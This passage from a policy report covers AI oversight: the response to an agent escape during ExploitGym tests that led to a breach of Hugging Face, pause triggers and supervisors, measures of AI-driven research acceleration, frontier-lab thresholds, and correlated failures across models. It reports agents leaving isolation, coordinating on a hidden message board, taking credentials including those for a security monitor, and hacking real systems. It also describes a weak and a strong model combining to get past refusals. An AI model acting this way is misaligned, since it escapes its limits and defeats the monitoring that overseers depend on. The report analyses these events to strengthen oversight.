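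A defender of NIST could rightly say that a careful organisation would have stopped the run on 27 June anyway, and that no document can supply good judgement. But some rules require very little judgement. For example, a rule that any contact with the internet ends the run would have applied whether or not the staff understood what the agents were doing.

### Partial stops and full pauses

NIST's advice concerns ceasing development and deployment, a step so drastic that people will tend to put it off. OpenAI's response after 19 July shows that smaller steps are possible. The last column of the table is a suggestion, not OpenAI's practice.

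| What OpenAI stopped | When | Who could hold the authority in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The active ExploitGym runs | From 19 July | The engineer on call, or an automatic limit |
| All new ExploitGym runs | 20 July | The head of testing |
| All use of the research model and its derivatives | 23 to 25 July | A named senior supervisor |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | August | The chief executive or the board |

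An engineer who can stop a single run does not need to be sure that a catastrophe is coming before doing so. Stopping a run on 27 June would have meant losing some of OpenAI's test results, whereas by August the company had to delay its main research.

The August pause shows that a company will sometimes stop without a legal order. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and moved staff to safety work. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays. But the pause came after the damage, and OpenAI alone decided what it covered and when it would end. Before resuming the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved well and its safeguards worked, but did not announce how much would be enough. It paused training again in September and shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

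A promise to pause in the future is less reliable because the company that made it can change it, as Anthropic did when it loosened its pledge in February 2026. The usual argument for loosening is that a careful developer who stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But a pledge with an exception for competition may never bind anyone. If two developers are a month apart and each promises to pause only when it has a six-month lead, neither has to pause while the race stays close, however dangerous the models become. A joint slowdown would avoid this problem. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to pace itself, with support from the heads of OpenAI and xAI.

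### Limits that do not wait for a reviewer

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Had this rule been in place on 19 July, the runs would have stopped by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June. Staff found out what was happening that day and considered it tolerable, so they could have called the alert a false positive. To prevent this, a developer has to write down before the test which events will end it, whatever the explanation. For ExploitGym, the list could include contact with the internet, messages between agents that are supposed to work alone, and any new administrator account. The first of these happened by 26 May, 46 days before the attack, and the last on 26 June. A halt in May might also have changed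 the research model, which was in training while the agents had their message board.

Strict conditions produce false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises 40 severe alerts a month, 39 of them false, and staff can clear three-quarters of the false ones within half an hour. They would pause about 11 runs, ten of them needlessly. If each pause lasted four hours, the needless ones would waste 40 hours of work a month, spread over many runs. A large developer could bear this, but if the number of alerts grew tenfold, staff would be tempted to clear them without looking.

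Half an hour may also be too long. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. During the incident, more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI is therefore building a system that ends a test if staff don't respond promptly, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. Agents must not have access to such a system. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A sensible precaution would be to end runs whenever the monitor stops reporting, so that an agent would gain nothing by disabling it.

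Some limits work without a monitor, such as a cap on effort for tasks that no model has solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A cap would probably have kept many of them off the board, but it would also make the test less useful, because stopping a model early reveals less about the most it can do. For tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may have to allow the longer runs and strengthen the isolation instead.

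### A named supervisor

Katten's lawyers want to apply an idea from financial regulation to AI. A US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself or its clients, remains responsible for its automated systems and must name the people who supervise them. An AI company could likewise make a senior person responsible for each highly autonomous system, with the authority to pause it and enough knowledge to recognise when to do so. Written procedures would set out how the company monitors the system, when a person must review its activity and who that person is. The duties would grow with the system's autonomy, so a model that drafts emails would need little more than ordinary oversight.

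This could have helped OpenAI considerably. The team that saw the message board in May would have known whom to tell. The staff on call on 27 June would have had to report to someone with a personal reason to ask what the agents might do next. That person would have had both reports before tests resumed on 7 July, and might have realised that repairing the service would not change the agents' behaviour.

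But finance has found that one supervisor, however conscientious, is not enough. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Brokers already had to have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset limits, and the regulator fined Knight $12 million because its controls were inadequate. The financial model that Katten recommends therefore includes automatic limits as well as named people.

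It also includes a regulator who can fine a firm or bar a supervisor from the industry. Without a regulator, the supervisor is just an employee whose manager may want the test finished on time. A company could also appoint someone too junior to stop a test, then blame them if something goes wrong. To avoid this, the company would have to let the supervisor halt a system without asking permission, protect them from dismissal for doing so, and require someone else to approve the restart.

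### Telling outsiders and practising the response

Hugging Face spent several days investigating an attack without knowing its source. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI informed Hugging Face promptly once it found the link, but a duty to notify victims is of little use until a developer knows there are victims.

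An earlier trigger would be the escape itself, whether or not it had harmed anyone. OpenAI's staff found the compromised service on 5 July and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, as is normal in computer security, but they made no similar report about the agents that had exploited it. A report might not have saved Hugging Face, since nobody yet knew it would be a target. But it would have given outside experts a chance to question the restart on 7 July and other developers a chance to check their own tests. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

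METR wants independent researchers to investigate what caused incidents such as a model's escape, including whether training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. A developer could therefore report within a day or so which models escaped, which systems they reached and whether they were still running, and report the causes later. Some laws now set deadlines for such reports.

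None of these measures will work well the first time people try them. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, and the last came just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. A company could rehearse by having a security team imitate an escaping agent when few people are at work. It would time how long staff took to stop every copy of the model, revoke its credentials and telephone an outside company that the agent might have reached. If this took five hours, the company would know that it could not yet meet a 30-minute rule, and it could hold off on its riskiest tests until a later drill went better.

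## AI that helps build its successors, and how often safeguards are revised

A drill of this kind tests whether staff can stop the models they have now. By the time a developer has acted on the results, it may have more capable models, which the old ones may have helped to build. Responsible-AI frameworks were designed for organisations that can study a system, adjust its safeguards and study it again before much has changed. Whether developers can still do this depends on how much AI research is already done by AI systems, whether that work speeds up progress, and how quickly developers can revise their rules.

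### Assistance, automation and self-improvement

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether different training data would make a model better at mathematics. With AI assistance, she asks a model to write some code, checks it, runs the experiment and interprets the result. With more automation, she gives an agent the question and gets back a finished experiment. In full recursive self-improvement, the model itself picks the problem, solves it and trains a successor, which repeats the process slightly better.

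People use the last term loosely. Two researchers at METR (2026) note that some writers apply it whenever a model's abilities help produce better models, some only when this feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only when the process is fully autonomous. Under the loosest of these definitions, it has been going on for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that the company has not reached that point.

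Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the dispute in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by asking about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems would keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining ideas may be too hard to find. Acceleration could also begin before research is fully automated. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models posed little risk of this kind. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration while people were still doing part of the work.

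The two also cause different safety problems, because automation leaves people understanding less of what goes into a model, while acceleration gives them less time to respond to what they find.

### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, performs. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that ranges from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records,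 and found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company lists two difficulties: AI is judging AI-generated work, and there is no standard method. The share could also mislead if it depends on the number of tasks. Suppose people lead 99 tasks a week and Claude leads one. If Claude then makes charts so easily that staff ask for 34 more, Claude leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, while people still lead the same 99. The rise from February to August is so steep that this probably doesn't explain all of it, but a reader can't tell how much of the 26% is work that people used to lead.

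In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

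Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but this count doesn't directly measure progress, and the company's supply of computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced, and people still set the research priorities.

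### Two outside assessments

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the part of the work that OpenAI's researchers had kept for themselves. Most earlier tests gave an agent a score to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model. This study instead used the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answer. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

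The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after trying small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers criticised the work in every one of dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

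Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. Some evidence suggests that models are improving at this kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Still, the result fits OpenAI's report that agents were doing a lot of the work by the summer of 2026 but not deciding whether it was worth doing.

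It is harder to establish whether all this has sped up progress. Anthropic had earlier found that its pace had not undergone a sustained doubling. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside view based on internal data and interviews with researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but expected the pace to increase further by default.

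The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a pace can double over one year without staying at that level, and some of the increase may come from more chips and more staff. But outsiders can't check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

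### A simple feedback model

A small amount of mathematics shows why a modest difference in the strength of the feedback matters so much. Let S stand for the quality of a developer's AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to produce a model of a given ability. Two things affect how fast S grows. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so further progress gets harder, and the exponent b measures how quickly this happens. Better software also produces better AI researchers, and the exponent a measures how much they help. The simplest equation with both effects is:

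dS/dt = S^(1-b) × S^a

Dividing both sides by S gives a proportional growth rate of S^(a-b). Every time S doubles, this rate changes by a factor of 2^(a-b), so each doubling takes 2^(b-a) times as long as the last. The table sets b to 1 and assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Strength of AI's help (a) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
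|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 78 months | 30 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the first row, progress slows down even though AI helps researchers a great deal. In the last row, S would reach infinity in less than eight years, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

The rows are hard to tell apart at first. When a is 1.2, the third doubling finishes about four and a half months earlier than it would at a steady pace, which an observer could easily attribute to a good year or a new data centre. A developer that waited for clear proof of acceleration would therefore get it only once each doubling was already much shorter.

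### What could slow the loop

In the model, *a* stays constant, but in reality it would probably fall as other inputs ran short. The most obvious of these is computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Suppose a research project takes three weeks of thinking and programming and one week of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 1.3 weeks instead of four, which is about three times as fast. If AI did that part instantly, the project would still take a week. After that, smarter models would speed up research only by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones.

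Cunningham and colleagues describe other limits. Some improvements work only in very large training runs, so a developer without more chips gets little from them. Good data may run short. AI may also improve only some parts of model training, in which case growth would speed up only until the other parts held it back. Some of these limits could loosen over time, because more capable models earn more money to spend on chips and data, but this would happen more slowly than software improves.

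Acceleration might also be confined to tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. It would still be likely to improve dangerous abilities such as hacking, because breaking into a computer system also has a clear result. Laboratory biology would probably lag behind, because better software doesn't make cells grow faster.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

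Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to find out which row of the table is closest to reality. The first is the return to research, meaning how much faster software improves when research effort grows faster. They set it at 1 because both had been growing about threefold a year. The second is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. The third is how much a model's capability rises when its software improves. They set this at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

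Nobody has measured the second quantity well. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

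They call the calculation rough, and different assumptions change its answer. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker. But 9% is an average over 16 points. If nearly all of the gain came with the last eight, the recent figure would be almost twice as high and above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency. The calculation uses threefold, but another estimate, which covers more of the development process, is tenfold. Tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average, while their lowest estimate for the largest models, 2.5-fold, would raise it to about 18%.

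Forecasts also vary widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that a key measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Two of the economics paper's authors, writing for METR, could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". A framework therefore has to work whether or not AI progress accelerates, and shouldn't depend on whether the calculation gives 9% or 15%.

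### How quickly a review goes out of date

Even without any acceleration, models improve quickly compared with how often the documents that govern them are revised. If a measure of ability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in T months. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR determines a task's length by timing skilled people on the same tasks, which are mostly in software.

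METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the horizon's doubling time at 89 days when measured from 2024, 131 days from 2023 and about 196 days from 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were close to four months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow between two reviews at each rate.

| Doubling time | Three months | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
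| 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 131 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first regular review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due in 2028. NIST also planned a formal review of its framework by 2028, separate from the revision the White House has since ordered. Over five years, a four-month doubling time would multiply the horizon by more than 32,000. This isn't a forecast, but it shows that a five-year cycle is too slow to keep up with this kind of growth. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their own frameworks at least once a year. That is better but still slow, given that the share of research that Claude led went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

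These numbers are uncertain for two reasons. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level in spring 2026, so the trend line is not a reliable guide to the newest models' horizons. A correction in March also lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

Risk doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that can do 16-hour tasks might be no more dangerous than one that can do eight-hour tasks if it has no access to anything important, or far more dangerous if the extra hours let it complete a cyberattack that the other would have to abandon. A general framework also needs less frequent revision than the details under it. NIST's advice to name the people responsible for a system will be as good in 2028 as it was in 2023, but developers need to revise their tests,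 thresholds and assumptions about what a model can't do often, because these go out of date.

### Thresholds for AI research automation

None of the three leading responsible-AI frameworks sets a threshold for the risk from AI that helps build its successors, although Anthony Barrett and colleagues drew attention to recursive improvement in 2022, while NIST was still drafting its framework. The largest frontier developers do set thresholds, and the table compares those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

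| Developer | Threshold | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tests on research and engineering tasks | Stronger security and safeguards |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research | An agent better than human research scientists, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
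| Anthropic | The model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams; for AI, roughly two years of past progress in one | Tests, staff surveys and estimates of the company's pace | A published argument about the remaining risk, with no automatic halt |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Early-warning tests | High security against theft, and a safety case |
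| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Early-warning tests | Still higher security, and a safety case |

These definitions are much harder to apply than a threshold for biological weapons, where a developer can at least set a list of problems and count the answers. "Substantially faster" has no number. OpenAI's "High" level depends on comparison with a hypothetical colleague, and OpenAI's automated research intern must be either just below that level or already past it. Anthropic's threshold has a number, but the company has to work out its own pace to use it. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown that people tend to answer such questions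 inaccurately.

Some thresholds also trigger too late. If OpenAI relied on the second sign for its "Critical" level, it would not have to stop until progress had run at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Three months at that pace amounts to 15 months of progress at the old one. Similarly, a developer can confirm that it made two years of progress in one year only after the year is over. It can act earlier on a projection, but it must then be willing to slow down because of an estimate that its own researchers will probably dispute.

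The security requirements are the most concrete part of the table. They make sense because anyone who stole a model that can do AI research could use it to speed up their own AI research. But they protect against outsiders, and do little if the model passes a flaw to its successor or if the developer's staff can no longer follow what the model is doing.

Some companies' frameworks set no specific threshold for the automation of AI research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and the risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither document required the company to notice if it was close to automating its own research.

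In his reply to METR in November 2026, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

### Reporting how much AI does

A framework first needs regular figures on how much of a developer's research is done by AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that benchmarks may not reflect what happens inside companies, and propose direct measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of people. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace. Cunningham and colleagues request figures including spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. No public data exist on how much of a developer's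 research budget goes on running AI researchers.

Anthropic's measurements show that such figures can be useful even when imperfect. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week, of which a person saw perhaps one in every one to two million. That may be enough if the automatic monitors are good. But the figures show that human oversight at Anthropic now depends almost entirely on other AI systems, which a framework that specifies only "human oversight" would not reveal.

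Voluntary reporting can also omit important information. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's role in training a smaller model, which saved its researchers several weeks, but didn't mention it in the 81-page safety document for the release. OpenAI itself wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Disclosing details of what works would help rivals go faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. This is a fair reason to keep some methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a percentage. A company can also give the details to an outside assessor who is allowed to publish a conclusion, as METR was. Outsiders then have to trust the assessor without being able to check its reasoning, which is a harder problem.

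### Reviews, approval and spare time

A developer can tie safeguard reviews to changes in the model instead of the calendar. It might review its safeguards whenever the share of AI-led research rises by ten percentage points, a new model scores well above the last on tests of research ability, or agents get permission to do something new, and at least every six months. Under the first rule, Anthropic would have had at least two reviews between February and August. A company could adjust how it calculates that share to avoid a review, so it would be better to use several triggers and have someone outside the research team calculate them.

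Reviews help only if there is time to act on them. Suppose a developer needs six months to build the safeguards for a model with a 40-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 2.8 times in that period, so the work has to start at about 14 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the work has to start at less than ten hours. Faster progress therefore requires a larger margin, and a developer that expects acceleration should use the shorter doubling time. In this example, both starting points are just inside the range that METR can measure reliably, which is another reason to start early. The margin also has to cover any wait for slow evidence, such as the laboratory trial with novices.

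Human approval is most valuable just before a model trains its successor, because a hidden fault can then spread to every later model. But nobody may ever explicitly decide to let a model do this. The model might write some of the code in March, choose some of the data in April and restart a failed run in May. The developer could therefore require a named person to approve every large training run before it starts. That person would see which parts of the code, data and goals came from a model, who checked them, and the results of that model's tests. For any unchecked parts, the approver could require an inspection or have a different model redo the work and compare the results.

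Approving every training run would take time, and if a company starts thousands of small runs a week, approval would soon become a formality. It would make sense to require approval only for runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power or that will produce a model able to do AI research itself. The approver also needs to be able to refuse without losing their job, like the supervisor who can stop a test.

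### Slowing down

If the reviews come out badly, a developer needs a way to slow development that is less drastic than closing its laboratories. Restricting one model doesn't slow research in general, because the computing power can go to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on models of GPT-6 Astra's class after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to that class fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls arrive. Some of that shift may be harmless or even good, since researchers might use the chips to study safety, but a developer that wants to slow research in general has to decide where the chips go.

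A proposal from IFP, an American think tank, would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a developer crossed one, incentives would lead it to move resources from that research to either helping people use existing AI or making further automation safer. The company could still use its chips and earn money, so its managers would have less reason to resist. Developers below the thresholds would be unaffected. The proposal's weakness is that somebody has to measure whether a threshold has been crossed, and existing thresholds are vague or slow to trigger. Using computing power to serve customers also brings in money that can pay for the next round of research.

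One reason to pace the whole industry is that a single company's restraint may only change which company is ahead. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace itself in September, he also asked for government regulation, outside evaluators inside the companies and cooperation between countries. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers argued for pacing in a paper the same month.

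The argument for a slower pace is stronger because the estimates are so uncertain. If acceleration begins, the early doublings will look almost normal, so people should agree on rules before the later ones. A slower pace would also let people use evidence that can't be hurried, such as laboratory trials, security drills and a few months of watching a model in limited use. If the feedback turned out to be weak, new models would have been delayed, but the companies could speed up again.

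Opponents disagree about both the danger and who should act. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not private companies acting alone. This is a reasonable objection to a private agreement between a few rivals, but a weaker one to pacing under a law. A private agreement could also break competition law and protect the firms already in the lead.

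A slowdown would have drawbacks. OpenAI points out that an automated researcher can also work on safety, so delaying it delays that work. A company or country that ignored the agreement could catch up. Chips would keep accumulating during a pause, so progress might jump when it ended. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, an immediate slowdown would give up useful products to prevent an acceleration that may never happen.

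A conditional agreement is easier to defend than an immediate pause. Companies would agree now on what to measure, who checks it and which result would require them all to slow down. They would keep working until that result appeared, so most of the lost progress would come only once there was evidence for slowing down. But they have to reach the agreement before that evidence exists, and they currently measure their own pace in different ways, if at all. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger role. That is probably right, since a developer that is ahead has little reason to accept a rival's figures, or to publish its own when they are bad.

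## Harms that no single organisation's assessment shows

Some harms come from what many organisations do at the same time, so people could miss them even if every AI company published honest figures about itself. Under NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation assesses its own systems. Each one may do this well without anyone noticing that they all depend on one model, that their agents can trigger each other's actions, or that small changes add up to a large one. US policy offers little help, since federal documents rarely mention multi-agent risks.

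### A hundred hospitals and one model

Suppose a hundred hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each has a 1% chance this year of a failure that makes the checks useless. If every hospital uses a different model and the failures are independent, the chance of exactly k failures is C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100-k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k hospitals out of a hundred. If they all use one model that fails everywhere together, there is a 1% chance that the checks fail at all hundred hospitals and a 99% chance that they fail at none.

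| | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure that each hospital records | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures at once | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance of a hundred failures at once | Practically zero | 1% |

The hospitals' risk assessors are right to answer 1% in both cases. But a hospital whose checks fail can normally borrow pharmacists from its neighbours, and in the last row none of them can spare any. The shared model would also have the better record in most years, which would probably encourage more hospitals to adopt it.

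Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, banks and hospitals around the world had to stop work that day. Engineers could repair the machines, and most customers recovered within days. A careful customer might have foreseen its own outage, but it had no easy way to know how many of the organisations it relied on would fail at the same time.

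### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying from several suppliers helps the hospitals only if the suppliers' models fail at different times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. The mistakes of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.

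A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A hospital that bought one as a backup for the other would have gained hardly any protection against errors.

These comparisons depend on what independence should look like, as Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, and they usually aren't. The problem is worse for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 paper, reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. But two forecasters who put every event at 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by that measure, simply because neither knows the outcomes. The exact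 figures are therefore doubtful, though it seems safe to conclude that a second supplier is worth less than it appears.

Copies of one model are even less independent of one another. In one experiment, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n-1)r), converts n forecasters whose errors have correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones. For ten agents it gives 1.4, and adding more copies could never raise it above 1.5. A company that has ten copies of a model check one another's work therefore gets little more than one independent opinion.

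Shared mistakes can also hurt people without any dramatic failure. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had picked at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none. The retailer from earlier and the other 19 firms could all meet the fairness ratio of 0.8 while rejecting the same people. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since 20 good recruiters would also reject many of the same unqualified people.

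### Agents that set each other off

Failures can also spread between systems that have little in common. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that a system that works as intended locally may still contribute to serious harm across a network. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

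That is a loss of about 6% of the remaining facts per rewrite. An editor who checked only one step might well accept that, particularly in an article rewritten to be funny. The model is old and nobody compared the rewrites with the original along the way, so a modern newsroom could do much better. But an editor who sees only the previous version can't measure the total loss, however good the model is.

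The best-documented real case is the crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion of their value in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to price changes that other automated traders had helped to cause. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not start it. These programs were much simpler than today's AI agents. Prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. The recovery began after an exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in one key contract for five seconds, a pause that no trading firm could have imposed on the others.

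The spread can be faster with hostile instructions. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, because each affected agent passed it on in routine exchanges. If the number of affected agents doubles every round, it reaches a million in 20 rounds.

Agents can also cause harm by combining abilities that are harmless separately. Another experiment in the same review paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one whose safeguards no longer worked. Alone, each model produced the vulnerable code the testers wanted in at most 3% of attempts, but together they succeeded in 43%. Each developer could have tested its own model correctly and found no problem. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents pooled their work, shows that such cooperation can arise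 without a person arranging it.

### Competition that rewards weaker safeguards

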